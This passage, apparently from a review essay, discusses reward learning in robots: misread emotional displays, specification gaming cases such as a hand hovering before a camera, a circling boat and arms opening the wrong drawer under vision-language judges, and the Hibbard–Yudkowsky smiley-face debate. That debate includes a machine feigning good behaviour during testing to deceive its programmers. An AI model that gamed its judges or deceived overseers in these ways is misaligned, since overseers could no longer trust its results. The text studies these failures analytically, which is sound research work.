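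This mistake is understandable. When a display depends on both the feedback and the program's expectation, as in Broekens and Chetouani's formula, the user knows what feedback she gave but can't see the expectation. So a face that changes right after she presses a button naturally looks like a reply.

Angelopoulos and colleagues at the University of Naples tried to fix the problem by separating the two messages. Their robot guessed a secret code of two coloured balls, and the user rated each guess from −3 to 3. While pointing at a ball, the robot showed hope with a fast, firm movement or fear with a hesitant one, depending on how settled its estimates were. After the rating, it showed joy with an open posture and a cheerful sound, or sadness by hunching forward and making a discouraged sound. Half of the 28 participants saw both kinds of display, and the other half saw only the reactions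 to their ratings.

| Measure | Reactions only | Both kinds of display | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believed the robot learned from their ratings | about 50% | 75% | 0.18 |
| Expected it to know what to do next | 64% | 78% | 0.65 |
| How well it met expectations (out of 5) | 3.3 | 3.9 | 0.07 |
| Average rating given to the robot | 0.09 | 0.93 | 0.07 |

Every difference favours the robot with both displays, but none is significant at the usual threshold of 0.05. The paper nevertheless treats its hypothesis about more favourable ratings as confirmed. With 14 people in each group, a few lucky guesses by the robot could also have raised the average rating.

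Even a larger version of this study would not show whether the redesign stopped users from misreading the robot, because neither group saw the old displays and the questions were about the robot's learning, not what its hesitation meant. The researchers had tested each display separately in earlier work, but users can recognise a display as fear without knowing what the fear is about.

The two laboratories also use "hope" for nearly opposite states. In Broekens and Chetouani's scheme, a robot that has nothing left to learn shows no hope, because it no longer anticipates errors. In the Naples scheme, a robot in that state shows the most hope, because hope stands for certainty. A user who had learned to read one of these robots would misread the other. The Naples display also reflects how stable the program's estimates are, not whether they are right, so a robot that had settled on the wrong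 ball would point at it and display great confidence.

### Sixty-one people and three colours

Lycklama à Nijeholt and Broekens (2023), in *The Role of Simulated Emotions in Reinforcement Learning*, ran a larger experiment in Delft. Sixty-one people taught a small humanoid robot, NAO, the names of three colours. The robot asked which colour its eyes should be, tried one, and asked whether it was correct. One group taught a robot that expressed no emotions. For the second group, the robot expressed joy, distress, hope and fear through poses and short phrases, such as "Oh no, it will go wrong". For the third, it also named the cause of its hope or fear, for example by saying that it was hoping for red. The program calculated all four emotions from the temporal-difference error, and ignored errors of 0.2 or less so that the robot would stop expressing emotions once it had learned the colours.

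The emotions made almost no difference. The robots learned equally fast, and people taught them in much the same way. After correction for multiple comparisons, the only significant difference was that people found the robot with emotions more novel than the one without (3.69 against 3.24 on a five-point scale). The robot that explained its emotions did not differ significantly from the robot without emotions, even in novelty.

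"I am hoping for red" could easily be misread too. The sentence means that the program predicts a better result than its current estimate for red, but a listener might think the robot likes red and ask for red to please it. There is no sign that people did so, since their choice of colours did not differ between the groups.

Lycklama à Nijeholt and Broekens conclude that such displays neither help nor hurt in simple tasks, which is somewhat stronger than the data support. With about 20 people per group, a comparison of two groups has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is large, around 0.9 standard deviations. Smaller benefits or harms could have gone unnoticed.

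People also had little use for the information in this task, because there were only three colours to learn and the teacher could do little except choose which one to ask for next. The researchers recommend that future tasks be more complex, give the robot more autonomy, and use emotions that show people how they can influence what it does. Broekens and Chetouani's bedroom scenario meets these conditions better, because the owner has to decide whether to interfere.

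### When the robot is right and the reader is wrong

The third question of the test is whether a behaviour departed from a documented intent. For a display, that intent covers both what the robot should show and what people should understand by it. Matarese and colleagues' robot seems to have shown the specified faces, but users still got the wrong idea. To catch such failures, designers also have to write down what people should understand, for instance that people who see a certain face should say the robot is unsure of its next move, and then ask people. The answers may not agree, as NICO's participants and annotators showed.

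The misread faces meet the second criterion and, on this reading of intent, the third. They don't meet the first, because the designers wrote the rule that turned the state of learning into a face, and feedback affected only when each face appeared. For the same reason, it is doubtful that they meet the fourth.

When a robot's reward does not depend on anyone's reaction, misreadings like these seem to tell us about people and very little about rewards. People see moods in all sorts of machines, and the same robot with the same reward might strike one audience as shy and another as careful. The Naples group responded to the misreading by redesigning the displays, not by changing what the robot was rewarded for.

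It fails when designers calculate the reward from people's reactions, because people's readings of the robot then become part of its training. The reversing car comes close to this, since its plan earned extra reward only if the model predicted that the driver would go. In the Naples study, a fixed rule decided when the robot hesitated, so it could not hesitate to win a better rating. If the program had been free to choose its displays, and if people do rate a hesitant robot more kindly, it would have learned to hesitate even when its estimates were settled. Its hesitation would then no longer have been a sign of how certain it was. None of these experiments gave the program that freedom, and the Naples data cannot show whether hesitant or confident pointing attracted higher ratings, if either did.

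Designers can prevent this by not letting the learning program change the display rule, as the Naples and Delft researchers did, but then the robot cannot correct a display that people misread. Roy and colleagues' beeping robots could adapt their sounds with less risk because their reward depended on being understood.

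## Experiments in which a system learned to look successful

Unlike the users of the beeping robots, most judges of robots score what they see, so a program can raise its score either by doing the task or by making it look done. The experiments on this problem mostly involve arms, boats and drawers instead of faces, which makes the gaming easier to measure because whether a drawer is open doesn't depend on the judge's opinion.

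### A hand in front of the camera

Some goals are easy to recognise but hard to write down as a reward, such as a backflip. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people pairs of video clips of a program's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and asked which was better. They used the answers to train a reward model, which gives every moment of a clip a number. If $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the totals for the two clips, the model predicts that a person will prefer the first with probability

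$$P = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1} + e^{R_2}}$$

If the predicted rewards total 2 for the first clip and 1 for the second, the predicted chance that the person picks the first is about 73%. If the person picks the second, training lowers the first total and raises the second. A reinforcement learning program practises to maximise the predicted reward, and people compare clips of its latest behaviour. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour.

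OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), which announced the work, also describes a well-known failure of the method. A robot that was supposed to grasp objects instead put its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it.

A single camera view contains little information about depth. A hand closed around a ball and a hand hovering in front of it can look nearly the same, so people will judge them alike and the reward model will learn to give them similar rewards. Suppose, with invented numbers, that anything that looks like a grasp gets a reward of 1, and that a half-trained hand manages a real grasp in three tries out of ten. Trying to grasp then gets 0.3 on average, while hovering gets 1 every time. The program will learn to hover because it is easier, even though the reward model never rated hovering above a real grasp.

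OpenAI fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped the raters judge depth. This suggests that the raters' view caused the problem. But the announcement omits the success rates before and after the change and the number of training runs that produced the trick. The Einstein head's chin bulge was also an appearance without a matching movement, although the head's designers wanted only the appearance.

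### A flipped brick and a burning boat

In two other well-known cases from the same period, nobody judged by eye. The reward came from numbers in a simulation.

In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, Popov and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated arm to pick up one Lego brick and stack it on another. Random movements almost never produce a stack, so the researchers also rewarded intermediate steps.

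| Step | What the program checked | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | The fingers are in a box around the first brick | 0.125 |
| Grasp | The first brick is at least 3 cm above the table | 0.25 |
| Stack | The bricks are stacked | 1.00 |

The grasping reward is a proxy based on the brick's height. The researchers reasoned that the brick could only reach the required height if the arm was holding it, which is true only if the program measures from a sensible point on the brick. While designing the reward, they used the wrong reference point (the brick's bottom face, according to Krakovna and colleagues), and the arm earned the reward by flipping the brick.

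Under another version of the reward, the arm held on to the brick instead of stacking it, because letting go ended the grasping reward before the stacking reward began. These flaws could be fixed, and the trained policies eventually stacked the bricks in 95.5% of 1,000 trials from random starting positions.

The boat comes from CoastRunners, a racing video game in which players score by hitting targets along the route, not by making progress round the course. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes how the program found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but it scored on average 20% higher than human players. This is a positive circuit, like the smile that never ends. Unlike the hovering hand, the boat does not look successful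 to anyone watching it.

These three cases date from 2016 and 2017, so they don't indicate how often current robots game their rewards.

### When a proxy can be gamed

Skalse and colleagues made the idea of gaming precise. Write $J(\pi)$ for the total reward that a policy $\pi$ earns on average. A proxy can be gamed if there are two policies, $\pi$ and $\pi'$, for which

$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_{\text{intended}}(\pi) > J_{\text{intended}}(\pi')$$

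Switching from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ then raises the score and makes the behaviour worse.

One of their examples is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally important to the owner. If the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, it cannot game a reward for the attic and the bedroom, even though that reward leaves out the kitchen. It can game a reward for the attic alone, because cleaning just the attic scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms.

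Proxies that cannot be gamed almost disappear once the robot may also act at random. An invented example shows why.

| Behaviour | Proxy | Intended reward |
|---|---|---|
| Blank face | 0 | 0 |
| Half smile | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Full smile | 1 | 1 |
| Full smile 60% of the time, otherwise blank | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The proxy ranks the first three behaviours correctly. But the mixture in the last row scores higher than the half smile on the intended reward and lower on the proxy, so switching from the mixture to the half smile counts as gaming. Some mixture will cause such a reversal unless the proxy gives the half smile exactly 0.5.

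Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that if a robot can use any policy, including random ones, a proxy is safe from gaming only if it ranks all policies exactly as the intended reward does, or if one of the two rewards is the same for every policy. The same is true if the robot is limited to policies that score close to the maximum, or to policies that rarely act at random. For any finite list of policies, there is a proxy that differs from the intended reward and cannot be gamed, but designers still have to find it. In the earlier example with the bared teeth, the three ready-made faces were a finite list, and their proxy could be gamed.

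The theorem is about what is possible, and its strict definition counts every reversal, however slight, even between two policies that no training run would reach. Skalse and colleagues stress that a proxy that can be gamed will not necessarily be gamed, and they wrote in 2022 that people had usually avoided the problem in practice, with some care.

### The bared teeth, with numbers

Suppose a robot head has one unit of effort to divide between pulling up its lips, $p$, and baring its teeth, $m$, so that $p + m = 1$. The recogniser's score is $S$ and people's rating is $H$:

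$$S = 0.4p + 0.6m, \qquad H = p - m$$

Replacing $m$ with $1 - p$ gives a score of $S = 0.6 - 0.2p$ and a rating of $H = 2p - 1$. Moving a tenth of the effort from the lips to the teeth therefore raises the score by 0.02 and lowers the rating by 0.2. If training starts from a pure lip pull, with a score of 0.4 and a rating of 1, it ends at fully bared teeth, with a score of 0.6 and a rating of −1.

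The recogniser's developers could easily miss this. Say they test it on photographs of people, in which the lip pull varies four times as much as the baring of teeth and the two are unrelated. The correlation between the score and people's ratings is then

$$\frac{0.4 - 0.6/16}{\sqrt{0.16 + 0.36/16}\,\sqrt{1 + 1/16}} \approx 0.82$$

which most people would take as a sign of a good recogniser. The photographs contain too few bared teeth for the mistake to matter much. A program that maximises the score moves to exactly the faces that the photographs lack, whereas one that fits a mapping, as the Einstein head's did, has no such pull.

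A smaller mistake might do no harm. If the recogniser gave bared teeth a weight of 0.39 instead of 0.6, maximising the score would lead to a full lip pull, which people like best. If the robot could leave some effort unused, this proxy would still count as gameable under the formal definition, because going from a blank face to bared teeth would raise the score by 0.39 and lower the rating by 1. But a program that searches well enough would move on from bared teeth to the full lip pull.

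### Robots trained by learned judges

Robot researchers now often get rewards from vision-language models, which process images and text together. The model takes pictures of the robot and an instruction, and scores how well the robot is doing. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) has the best measurements of what robots learn from such scores.

Researchers trained a simulated arm to open the middle one of several drawers, using a reward model called Robometer. The simulator recorded which drawer actually opened, but the reward model had no access to that record. Training raised the success rate by 10.2 percentage points, from a starting rate of 17.2%. It also raised the rate at which the arm opened the wrong drawer and failed the task by 10.9 points, from 14.1%. When the researchers based the reward on the simulator's record instead, success rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures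 rose by only 1.6 points, a change too small to distinguish from chance.

They then ran the policies on a physical arm, without further training.

| Policy | Opened the right drawer | Failed by opening the wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| Before reward training | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Trained on Robometer's score | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Trained on the simulator's record | 20.0% | 10.0% |

The 14.2-point gap between the two trained policies in the last column is uncertain, with a 95% interval from about 4 to 25 points, but it is in the same direction as the gap in the simulation. The two kinds of training differed only in the reward.

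The wrong drawer did not need to outscore the right one. Before training, Robometer gave successful attempts 0.64 on average, wrong-drawer failures 0.61 and all attempts together 0.32. Most attempts achieved very little and scored low. Training of this kind multiplies the frequency of each outcome by a factor that grows with its score, roughly

$$\text{new share} \propto \text{old share} \times e^{\lambda \times \text{score}}$$

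where $\lambda$ is the strength of the training. If every attempt got the average score of its group, a strength of 2 would raise successes from 17% to 30% and wrong-drawer failures from 14% to 23%, both at the expense of the attempts that achieved little. An outcome starts to grow if it scores above the average of the outcomes it can replace.

Luo and colleagues used this rule to predict the results of a second simulated task, in which the arm had to stack a red cube on a block and leave a similar cube alone. They expected training on Robometer to increase wrong stacks in one arrangement of the cubes but not in two others. Wrong stacks rose from 20% to 69% in the first arrangement and disappeared in the other two.

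The drawer result would be hard to notice without a separate record of what happened. Robometer scored a random success above a random failure 85% of the time, but only 54% of the time, close to chance, when the failure was a wrong drawer. The success rate also rose during training. The same could happen with a robot head that at first mostly makes blank faces. If the recogniser scores both smiles and grimaces well above blank faces, training will produce more of both, and designers who count only the smiles will see an improvement.

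Results are worse when a robot has to learn from scratch. In *SOLE-R1*, Schroeder, Weng and colleagues (2026) started robots with random movements on 40 tasks, with a model's estimate of progress as the only reward. The robots succeeded at least 50% of the time on only seven tasks with GPT-5 as the judge, and on five with Gemini 3 Pro. Most of the failures were cases of gaming, in which the estimate was high but real success was low. With SOLE-R1 as the judge, the robots reached the same success rate on 24 tasks, and when they failed, it was more often because the scores were too flat or noisy to learn from. The researchers built SOLE-R1 themselves, and newer general models may judge better than the ones they tested.

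*From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) describes a simulated nut-assembly task in which the predicted reward rose throughout training, but the program never completed the task. *RoboReward* (2026) gives examples of such mistakes on real robots. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a model designed for robotics, gave full marks to a robot holding a toy monkey above a towel instead of placing it on the towel. This resembles the case of the hovering hand, except that a program gave the rating instead of a person. The same model gave only 2 out of 5 to a robot that had succeeded in opening a drawer.

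Language models can also write rewards as code. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 write extra rewards for programs learning to solve simple grid puzzles. One common fault was "reward flooding", in which bonuses pile up whether or not the program finishes the task. On a puzzle about avoiding lava, programs succeeded 38.2% of the time with the extra rewards and 64.4% without them, although results varied widely between runs. On another puzzle, up to three rounds of diagnosis and revision raised success from 31.2% to 86.7%. Much of the improvement seems to come from telling the model about typical mistakes, since further revision made no reliable difference when the researchers gave that advice from the start. The researchers treat high reward with low success as a warning sign, not as proof of gaming, because a program may simply have failed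 to learn.

### What the remedies can fix

A second camera would probably have exposed the hovering hand, because the gap between hand and object is visible from the side. Schroeder and colleagues also list incomplete views among the recurring causes of wrong scores. But more views help only if the judge would score a complete view correctly. Robometer's input showed which drawer was open, yet when Luo and colleagues changed the instruction to name the upper drawer, it still rated attempts that opened the middle one higher. Similarly, a recogniser that gives too much weight to bared teeth will do so from any angle.

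Collecting new human labels during training fixes a different problem, which is that early clips can leave out behaviour that matters later. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the beginning, the program playing the video game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but never tried to win any, so rallies went on for ever. The labels in this test were accurate because they came from the game's real score, but the early clips did not contain enough information about the later play. New labels would also stop the bared teeth, because people would mark them down as soon as the robot tried them, but would not have stopped the hovering hand, because a rater who cannot see depth would keep misjudging the clips.

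Designers can also limit how far training moves a policy from its starting point. This works well when the proxy is a good guide at first and fails later. Skalse and colleagues cite several experiments in which real performance rose along with the proxy and then suddenly collapsed, so a well-placed limit would have kept the gains. No limit would work for the bared teeth. Halfway, at $p = 0.5$, the score has risen to 0.5 and the rating has already dropped to 0. Luo and colleagues likewise found that wrong-drawer failures increased with distance from the starting policy at every point they measured, so gentler training only slowed the increase.

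Stricter scoring has a similar weakness. *VLAW* (2026) describes a vision-language judge that too often answered "yes" when asked whether an attempt had succeeded. Counting an attempt as successful only if the model gave "yes" a probability above 0.8 sharply reduced false successes, but a stricter threshold doesn't remove mistakes the model is confident about. In one set of drawer attempts, a threshold of 0.6 on Robometer's probability of success accepted 89% of the wrong-drawer failures but only 73% of the real successes.

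The most effective fix in these studies changed the reward. After each simulated attempt, Luo and colleagues put every object not named in the instruction back in its original position, redrew the images and had Robometer score those instead. An arm that had opened the wrong drawer then appeared to have done nothing. On the physical robot, policies trained this way opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials, down from 24.2%, with about the same success rate. The method requires a simulator, and designers have to know which changes should not count. They can tell this from an instruction to open a particular drawer, but they cannot tell from the instruction "smile" which parts of the face should stay still.

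Training the judge on failures also seems worthwhile. When Schroeder and colleagues trained a version of SOLE-R1 only on expert attempts, gaming increased substantially because the model gave high scores to situations that looked close to the goal. A smile recogniser might likewise need many photographs of grimaces in its training data.

Luo and colleagues also propose a check before training starts. The designers run the untrained policy repeatedly, sort the results by hand if necessary, and see whether any kind of failure scores above the outcomes it could replace. The check gave the right answer in all nine of their studies, and in seven they made the prediction before training. It needs 120 to 512 attempts, whereas a single training run takes 5,040. But it can only detect failures that the robot already produces, so it would miss bared teeth if the head never bares them before training.

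### Striking stories and missing ones

People retell the story of the burning boat because it is funny, but nobody collects accounts of runs in which the boat finished the race. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) gathers many cases of this kind and sorts them into flawed rewards and badly constrained environments. These cases can't show how often systems game their training, because that would also require knowing how many training runs went well.

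Some studies do count both. Skalse and colleagues cite experiments by Pan and colleagues in 2022, in which training on hand-built proxies led to gaming in five of nine settings. Luo and colleagues used a more restricted form of training and found that wrong-object failures increased in 11 of 20 runs. Neither figure estimates the rate for robots in general, because the researchers chose imperfect proxies, or tasks with a tempting wrong object, to study the problem. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey about language models, advises against pooling different kinds of gaming into one rate. It recommends that researchers report, among other things, the number of independent runs, the rule for deciding what counts as gaming, and whether the behaviour persists after they close the loophole. The drawer study reports all of these, while the account of the robot hand describes only the repair.

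The selection also hides cases of gaming, because they become anecdotes only if somebody notices them. The boat's gaming was easy to notice because the boat was on fire. A robot that learns to look successful to the people or programs judging it will usually be recorded as a success. If Luo and colleagues had relied on Robometer's overall accuracy and the rising success rate, they would have reported that training worked.

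## The argument over a machine rewarded by human smiles

The robots that learned to look successful produced a display, and a person or a program scored it. In a long debate between Bill Hibbard and Eliezer Yudkowsky, the smile is instead on a person's face, and the machine is rewarded for it. The machine may have no face, and it can use any means available to produce the smile.

### Hibbard's proposal

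In *Super-intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2001) expected people to build intelligent machines within about a hundred years, and machines far more intelligent than themselves soon afterwards. He wanted to give these machines values rather than control them with laws, such as Isaac Asimov's rule that a robot may not injure a human being. Laws are ambiguous, and he worried about a "super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes".

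He proposed that engineers first build fairly simple machines that learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. They would then build the trained recogniser into a more complex machine, which would receive positive reinforcement when people were happy and negative reinforcement when they were unhappy. The complex machine could also learn to predict people's future happiness, health and wealth, and use those predictions as values.

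Hibbard warned against reducing human happiness to a single number. A machine that maximised average happiness might cause the deaths of unhappy people. For example, if three people score 9, 8 and 1, the average is 6, and it rises to 8.5 if the third person dies. He suggested a mother's love as a better model, because a mother values each child and focuses on the one who needs her. He did not turn this into a formula.

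### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky, then a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, used the plan as an example of technical failure in a draft book chapter in 2006. He asked whether such a machine would fill the galaxy with microscopic pictures of smiley-faces. Yudkowsky later set out the reasoning in an essay called *Magical Categories*. It rests on four premises:

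1. The recogniser learns what happiness looks like from labelled examples.
2. Many different concepts fit those examples.
3. These concepts disagree about cases that nobody thought to include.
4. A powerful machine will seek out such cases if they bring more reward.

The number of concepts that fit is easy to underestimate. If each pixel is black or white, there are $2^9 = 512$ possible pictures three pixels wide and three high, and therefore $2^{512}$ ways to sort them into smiles and everything else. If somebody labels 100 of the pictures, $2^{412}$ of those ways, or about $10^{124}$, still agree with every label. Yudkowsky's example uses pictures 256 pixels square, which gives $2^{65536}$ possible pictures and vastly more ways to sort them.

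The labels alone therefore can't determine which concept the program learns. That also depends on the program's inductive bias, its built-in tendency to choose some concepts over others. A program with a suitable bias can still choose well, since most of those $10^{124}$ concepts are gibberish that no sensible program would pick.

Yudkowsky illustrates a bad choice with a story that he could not trace and that may be untrue. Army researchers trained a neural network on 50 photographs of forest with camouflaged tanks and 50 without. It then classified another 100 photographs perfectly but failed the Pentagon's own tests. The photographs with tanks had all been taken on cloudy days, so the network had learned to recognise clouds. The extra photographs could not expose the mistake because they came from the same days. Rogero describes pneumonia models that failed in much the same way, by learning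 to recognise hospitals.

Nobody can build a molecular smiley-face today, so nobody would think to label one. Whether it should count as a smile also depends on why people care about smiles, which a label does not record. Yudkowsky points out that someone sorting artworks might say the Mona Lisa is obviously smiling, although she is only paint.

The machine's power matters because it changes which smiles are easiest to produce. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a good joke earns one smile, and that a machine able to assemble molecules could make a trillion tiny smiling faces with the same effort. While the machine is too weak to make the faces, it tells jokes and its designers are pleased. A reader of the essay added in the comments that if the machine foresaw the trillion faces, the few smiles it could earn during testing would hardly matter to it, and it would behave well mainly to deceive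 its programmers.

Yudkowsky's second argument does not depend on a faulty recogniser. Even if the recogniser classified every human expression exactly as Hibbard would, the machine could still fix people's faces in a permanent smile and make copies. The smile is a proxy for happiness, and recognising smiles more accurately does not make it a better one. Hibbard could fairly answer that his machine would also take account of voices, posture and health, on which a person with a paralysed face would presumably score badly. But these are proxies too, and a machine might find a way to satisfy all of them without making anyone happy.

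### Whether a clever machine would make the mistake

The two men argued by email in June 2006. Hibbard (2006) wrote that anyone able to build a superintelligence could also build a recogniser more accurate than any human, which would "certainly not be fooled" by smiley-faces. In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) called the objection contradictory because it assumes a machine clever enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to distinguish a smiley-face from a human face. He was denying that the recogniser would still have the wrong concept once the machine was powerful enough for the error to matter.

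Hibbard also complained that Yudkowsky had confused reinforcement learning with one algorithm. The tank story is about a neural network, whereas Hibbard used "reinforcement learning" to mean any framework that separates a machine's motives from its means of pursuing them. He was right that the tank story cannot discredit the whole framework. But Yudkowsky's objection does not depend on neural networks, because any program that learns a concept from examples has to choose among the concepts that fit them.

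Yudkowsky (2006) replied that telling two pictures apart is trivial, since a program only has to check whether their pixels differ. The problem is knowing which classification people want, and a network of any size would lack that information because the pictures do not contain it. The army could have used the same photographs and labels to train a network to detect cloudy days, and one that learned to detect tanks instead would have seemed just as stupid.

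Yudkowsky seems right about this. A clever machine might understand that people don't want smiley-faces, but its reward would still come from the recogniser. The drawer experiments show the problem on a small scale, since Robometer scored the wrong drawer nearly as high as the right one although it could detect which was open. Hibbard's original plan is particularly vulnerable to this problem because the recogniser comes from "relatively simple machines" and stays fixed while the rest of the system becomes more intelligent.

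By then Hibbard had dropped the hard-wired recogniser from his plan. In an email of 7 June, he repudiated it and asked Yudkowsky to criticise a design from 2004 instead. In that design, one process keeps learning to recognise people and their happiness, and is reinforced when the people it currently recognises agree with it. Another learns how to behave, and is reinforced by the happiness that the first recognises.

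This resembles collecting new human labels during training, which would have stopped the robot head from baring its teeth. Yudkowsky answered that the machine could produce molecular speakers that chirp "Yes! Good job!" The design is vulnerable to this because the recogniser also decides who counts as a person. If it ever accepts a speaker as a person, the speaker's agreement will confirm the mistake. People can correct the recogniser before that happens, so the design's safety depends on whether they find the errors before the machine can manufacture agreement.

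Hibbard also listed six conditions for a fair test case. For instance, the machine should count the dead as maximally unhappy, weigh unhappiness more heavily than happiness, and model what makes each person happy in the long term. Counting the dead removes the incentive in the earlier example, because the third person's death lowers the average from 6 to about 5.7 if 0 is the lowest possible score. Yudkowsky compared the conditions to rearranging deck chairs on the Titanic. The first condition is that the machine recognises emotions as accurately as any human, and he suggested changing this to a machine that classifies them "in the same way humans do". Meeting the reworded condition would require already having solved the problem they were arguing about.

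### Whether the reward becomes the goal

Both men assumed that the machine would pursue whatever its reward measures. A planning program, such as the one in Sadigh and colleagues' car, does this because it is built to. But a system trained with rewards need not have the reward as its goal, and more recent critics reject the smiley-face argument on these grounds.

Suppose a woman watches a learning machine through a webcam and presses a reward button whenever it makes her smile. Each press strengthens whatever processing led to the smile. After long training, the machine might have many habits, such as telling a joke when somebody is nearby, without wanting either smiles or button presses. Human brains also seem to learn from something like a reward signal, but most people care more about their friends and their work than about the signal. The prediction that the machine would paralyse the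 woman's face is therefore a claim about what training produces inside the machine, and it needs evidence.

A machine with only the habit of joking might tell jokes at a funeral, but it would have no reason to manufacture faces. This does not make the scheme safe. Critics who make this argument generally expect something to go wrong with it, but they say no one knows what.

One good reply is that training tends to favour compact solutions. A general ability to plan, combined with a few simple goals, may be more compact than thousands of separate habits, and it works better in new situations. This argument is strongest for systems that learn many different tasks. A robot trained only to make people smile would gain little from general planning, so habits seem more likely there. The claim that planning with goals is more compact is also still a conjecture. Even if it is true, the robot's goal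 could be anything that went along with smiles during training, so the argument gives no particular reason to expect smiley-faces.

Another reply is that a language model has read about reward buttons before anyone rewards it, so it could try to exploit one without first discovering the idea by chance. But a system can know how to get a reward without wanting it. That knowledge makes the model more likely to try the exploit once, and if the exploit works, training will strengthen whatever led the model to try it.

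Habits may also be hard to replace. An untested joke that earns 10% more reward may never displace one that has worked hundreds of times, but one that earns ten times as much probably would. This suggests that training would leave small loopholes unused more often than enormous ones, provided the machine tries the enormous ones while it is still learning.

Some defenders say they meant the smiley-faces as an example of a class of bad outcomes that nobody knows how to rule out, not as a forecast. That is a reasonable argument against building the machine, since the people who want to build it should have to show that it is safe. It is a much weaker argument that disaster is likely.

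### Loosemore's checking code

In *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, Loosemore calls the galaxy-filling machine the "Smiley Tiling Berserker". He denies that a sensibly designed machine would carry out such an extreme plan just because it scored well. Designers could include code that checks the machine's plans against what the programmers now say they intended.

According to Loosemore, Yudkowsky agreed in 2011 that such a check would be a very good idea, but warned that a machine might best satisfy its programmers by rewiring their brains. Loosemore asks why the machine would not check with them before the rewiring. He thinks Yudkowsky had tacitly assumed that the machine values efficiency above everything else.

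Yudkowsky and Loosemore seem to have different designs in mind. Yudkowsky's machine maximises the programmers' satisfaction, so it could game that satisfaction like any other reward. Loosemore's machine is not allowed to act until the programmers approve, and no amount of reward can outweigh that condition. If rewiring needs approval and the programmers refuse, the machine has to go back to telling jokes.

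Loosemore's design is better, but it still depends on classification, because the machine has to determine which actions need approval and what counts as a yes. People also approve of things they misunderstand, and the raters who watched a robot hand hover in front of a ball would have approved of that under this design too.

Loosemore also criticises the doomsday arguments for relying on a "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility", the assumption that a machine would treat its own conclusions as beyond question. He says an intelligent machine would know that its concepts are vague and its reasoning fallible. He prefers designs in which many weak constraints jointly determine behaviour, so that no single definition of a smile could control it. He counts about seven billion human beings as working examples, though nobody has built a complete machine of this kind.

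This works only if the machine is also uncertain about its goal. A machine can be very unsure whether a plan will produce smiles without doubting that it should produce them. Loosemore's many constraints would help if they included things people care about besides smiling, but designers would then have to build those constraints into the machine.

### Smiles and laughter as feedback in practice

In *Learning via social awareness* (2018), Jaques, McCleary and colleagues hoped, much as Hibbard had, that a system motivated by people's expressed satisfaction would be less likely to act against their interests. They tested a modest version of this idea with Sketch RNN, a program that turns a list of 128 numbers into a simple drawing, such as a cat or a crab.

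In a pilot study with seven people, those who liked a sketch tended to look content or amused, and those who disliked it tended to look sad or to frown in concentration. The correlations were about 0.4 to 0.6 in magnitude. The researchers then recorded 28 people's reactions to 334 sketches by webcam. One neural network learned to predict the reactions from the 128 numbers, and another learned to adjust the numbers to improve the predicted reaction. This was not reinforcement learning, because the program did not show people new sketches as it learned.

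The adjusted sketches produced significantly more amusement and less sadness in 76 new people. Contentment and concentration also changed in the hoped-for direction, but not significantly. In a separate test, 79 people compared pairs of sketches and preferred the adjusted one about 62% of the time (2,843 choices to 1,770).

The program apparently learned that people smile more at cats with larger, smiling faces, so it learned to draw smiling cats although nobody had asked for them. The drawn smiles could have earned more reward without making the sketches better, since people may smile back at a badly drawn cat. The preference test makes that less likely, because it measured people's opinions of the sketches rather than their facial expressions.

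Jaques and colleagues also noticed people smiling for reasons unrelated to how good the sketches were. Some smiled at the idea of a computer that draws, and some at their own faces on the screen. One smiled broadly at a scribble. People also looked sadder the more sketches they had seen, so the same expression could mean different things early and late in a session. The program could not exploit most of this because it controlled only the drawing. If it had controlled the whole screen, it might have learned that showing people their own faces produced more smiles than any sketch.

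Weber, Ritschel and colleagues (2018), in *How to Shape the Humor of a Robot*, did use reinforcement learning. Their small robot, Reeti, chose between three types of joke, funny faces, sounds and combinations of these. For each choice it received the reward

$$R = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\text{average smile score}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\text{average laughter score})$$

with both averages taken from the punchline onwards. The scores were the recognition software's estimates of how likely it was that the listener was smiling or laughing. Twenty-four students each sat through two sessions of 25 actions, one with the learning robot and one with a robot that chose at random. Half of them met the learning robot first.

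Across both sessions, learning did not make the robot measurably more amusing to people. The paper gives a p-value of .022 for this comparison, which would normally count as significant, but its text reports no effect. The printed figure is probably a misprint, because the average difference of 0.0123 and standard error of 0.0157 give a p-value of about .22 on a one-tailed test.

The researchers then looked at the first session alone. The 12 people who started with the learning robot were significantly more amused than the 12 who started with the random one (p = .02), a large difference. Weber and colleagues conclude that learning worked and that first impressions carried over into the second session. But the first group was also more amused over both sessions together, even though each group met both robots. A simpler explanation is that this group happened to contain people who smile more.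 The two groups rated their own sense of humour about equally, but that rating does not measure how readily they smile. Comparing each person's responses to the two robots avoids this problem, and that comparison showed no significant difference.

The amusement level in these tests was also the robot's reward. A higher level would show that the robot had learned to earn more reward, but the smiles might still have been polite or embarrassed. The questionnaires could have provided a separate check, but they sometimes favoured the random robot, which Weber and colleagues attribute to its greater variety. The learning robot often came to use one kind of action most, much as Pepper settled on a few gestures. It showed no sign of finding a strange new way to get laughs, and had little room to do so, because the researchers had supplied all 108 jokes, 19 faces and 23 sounds.

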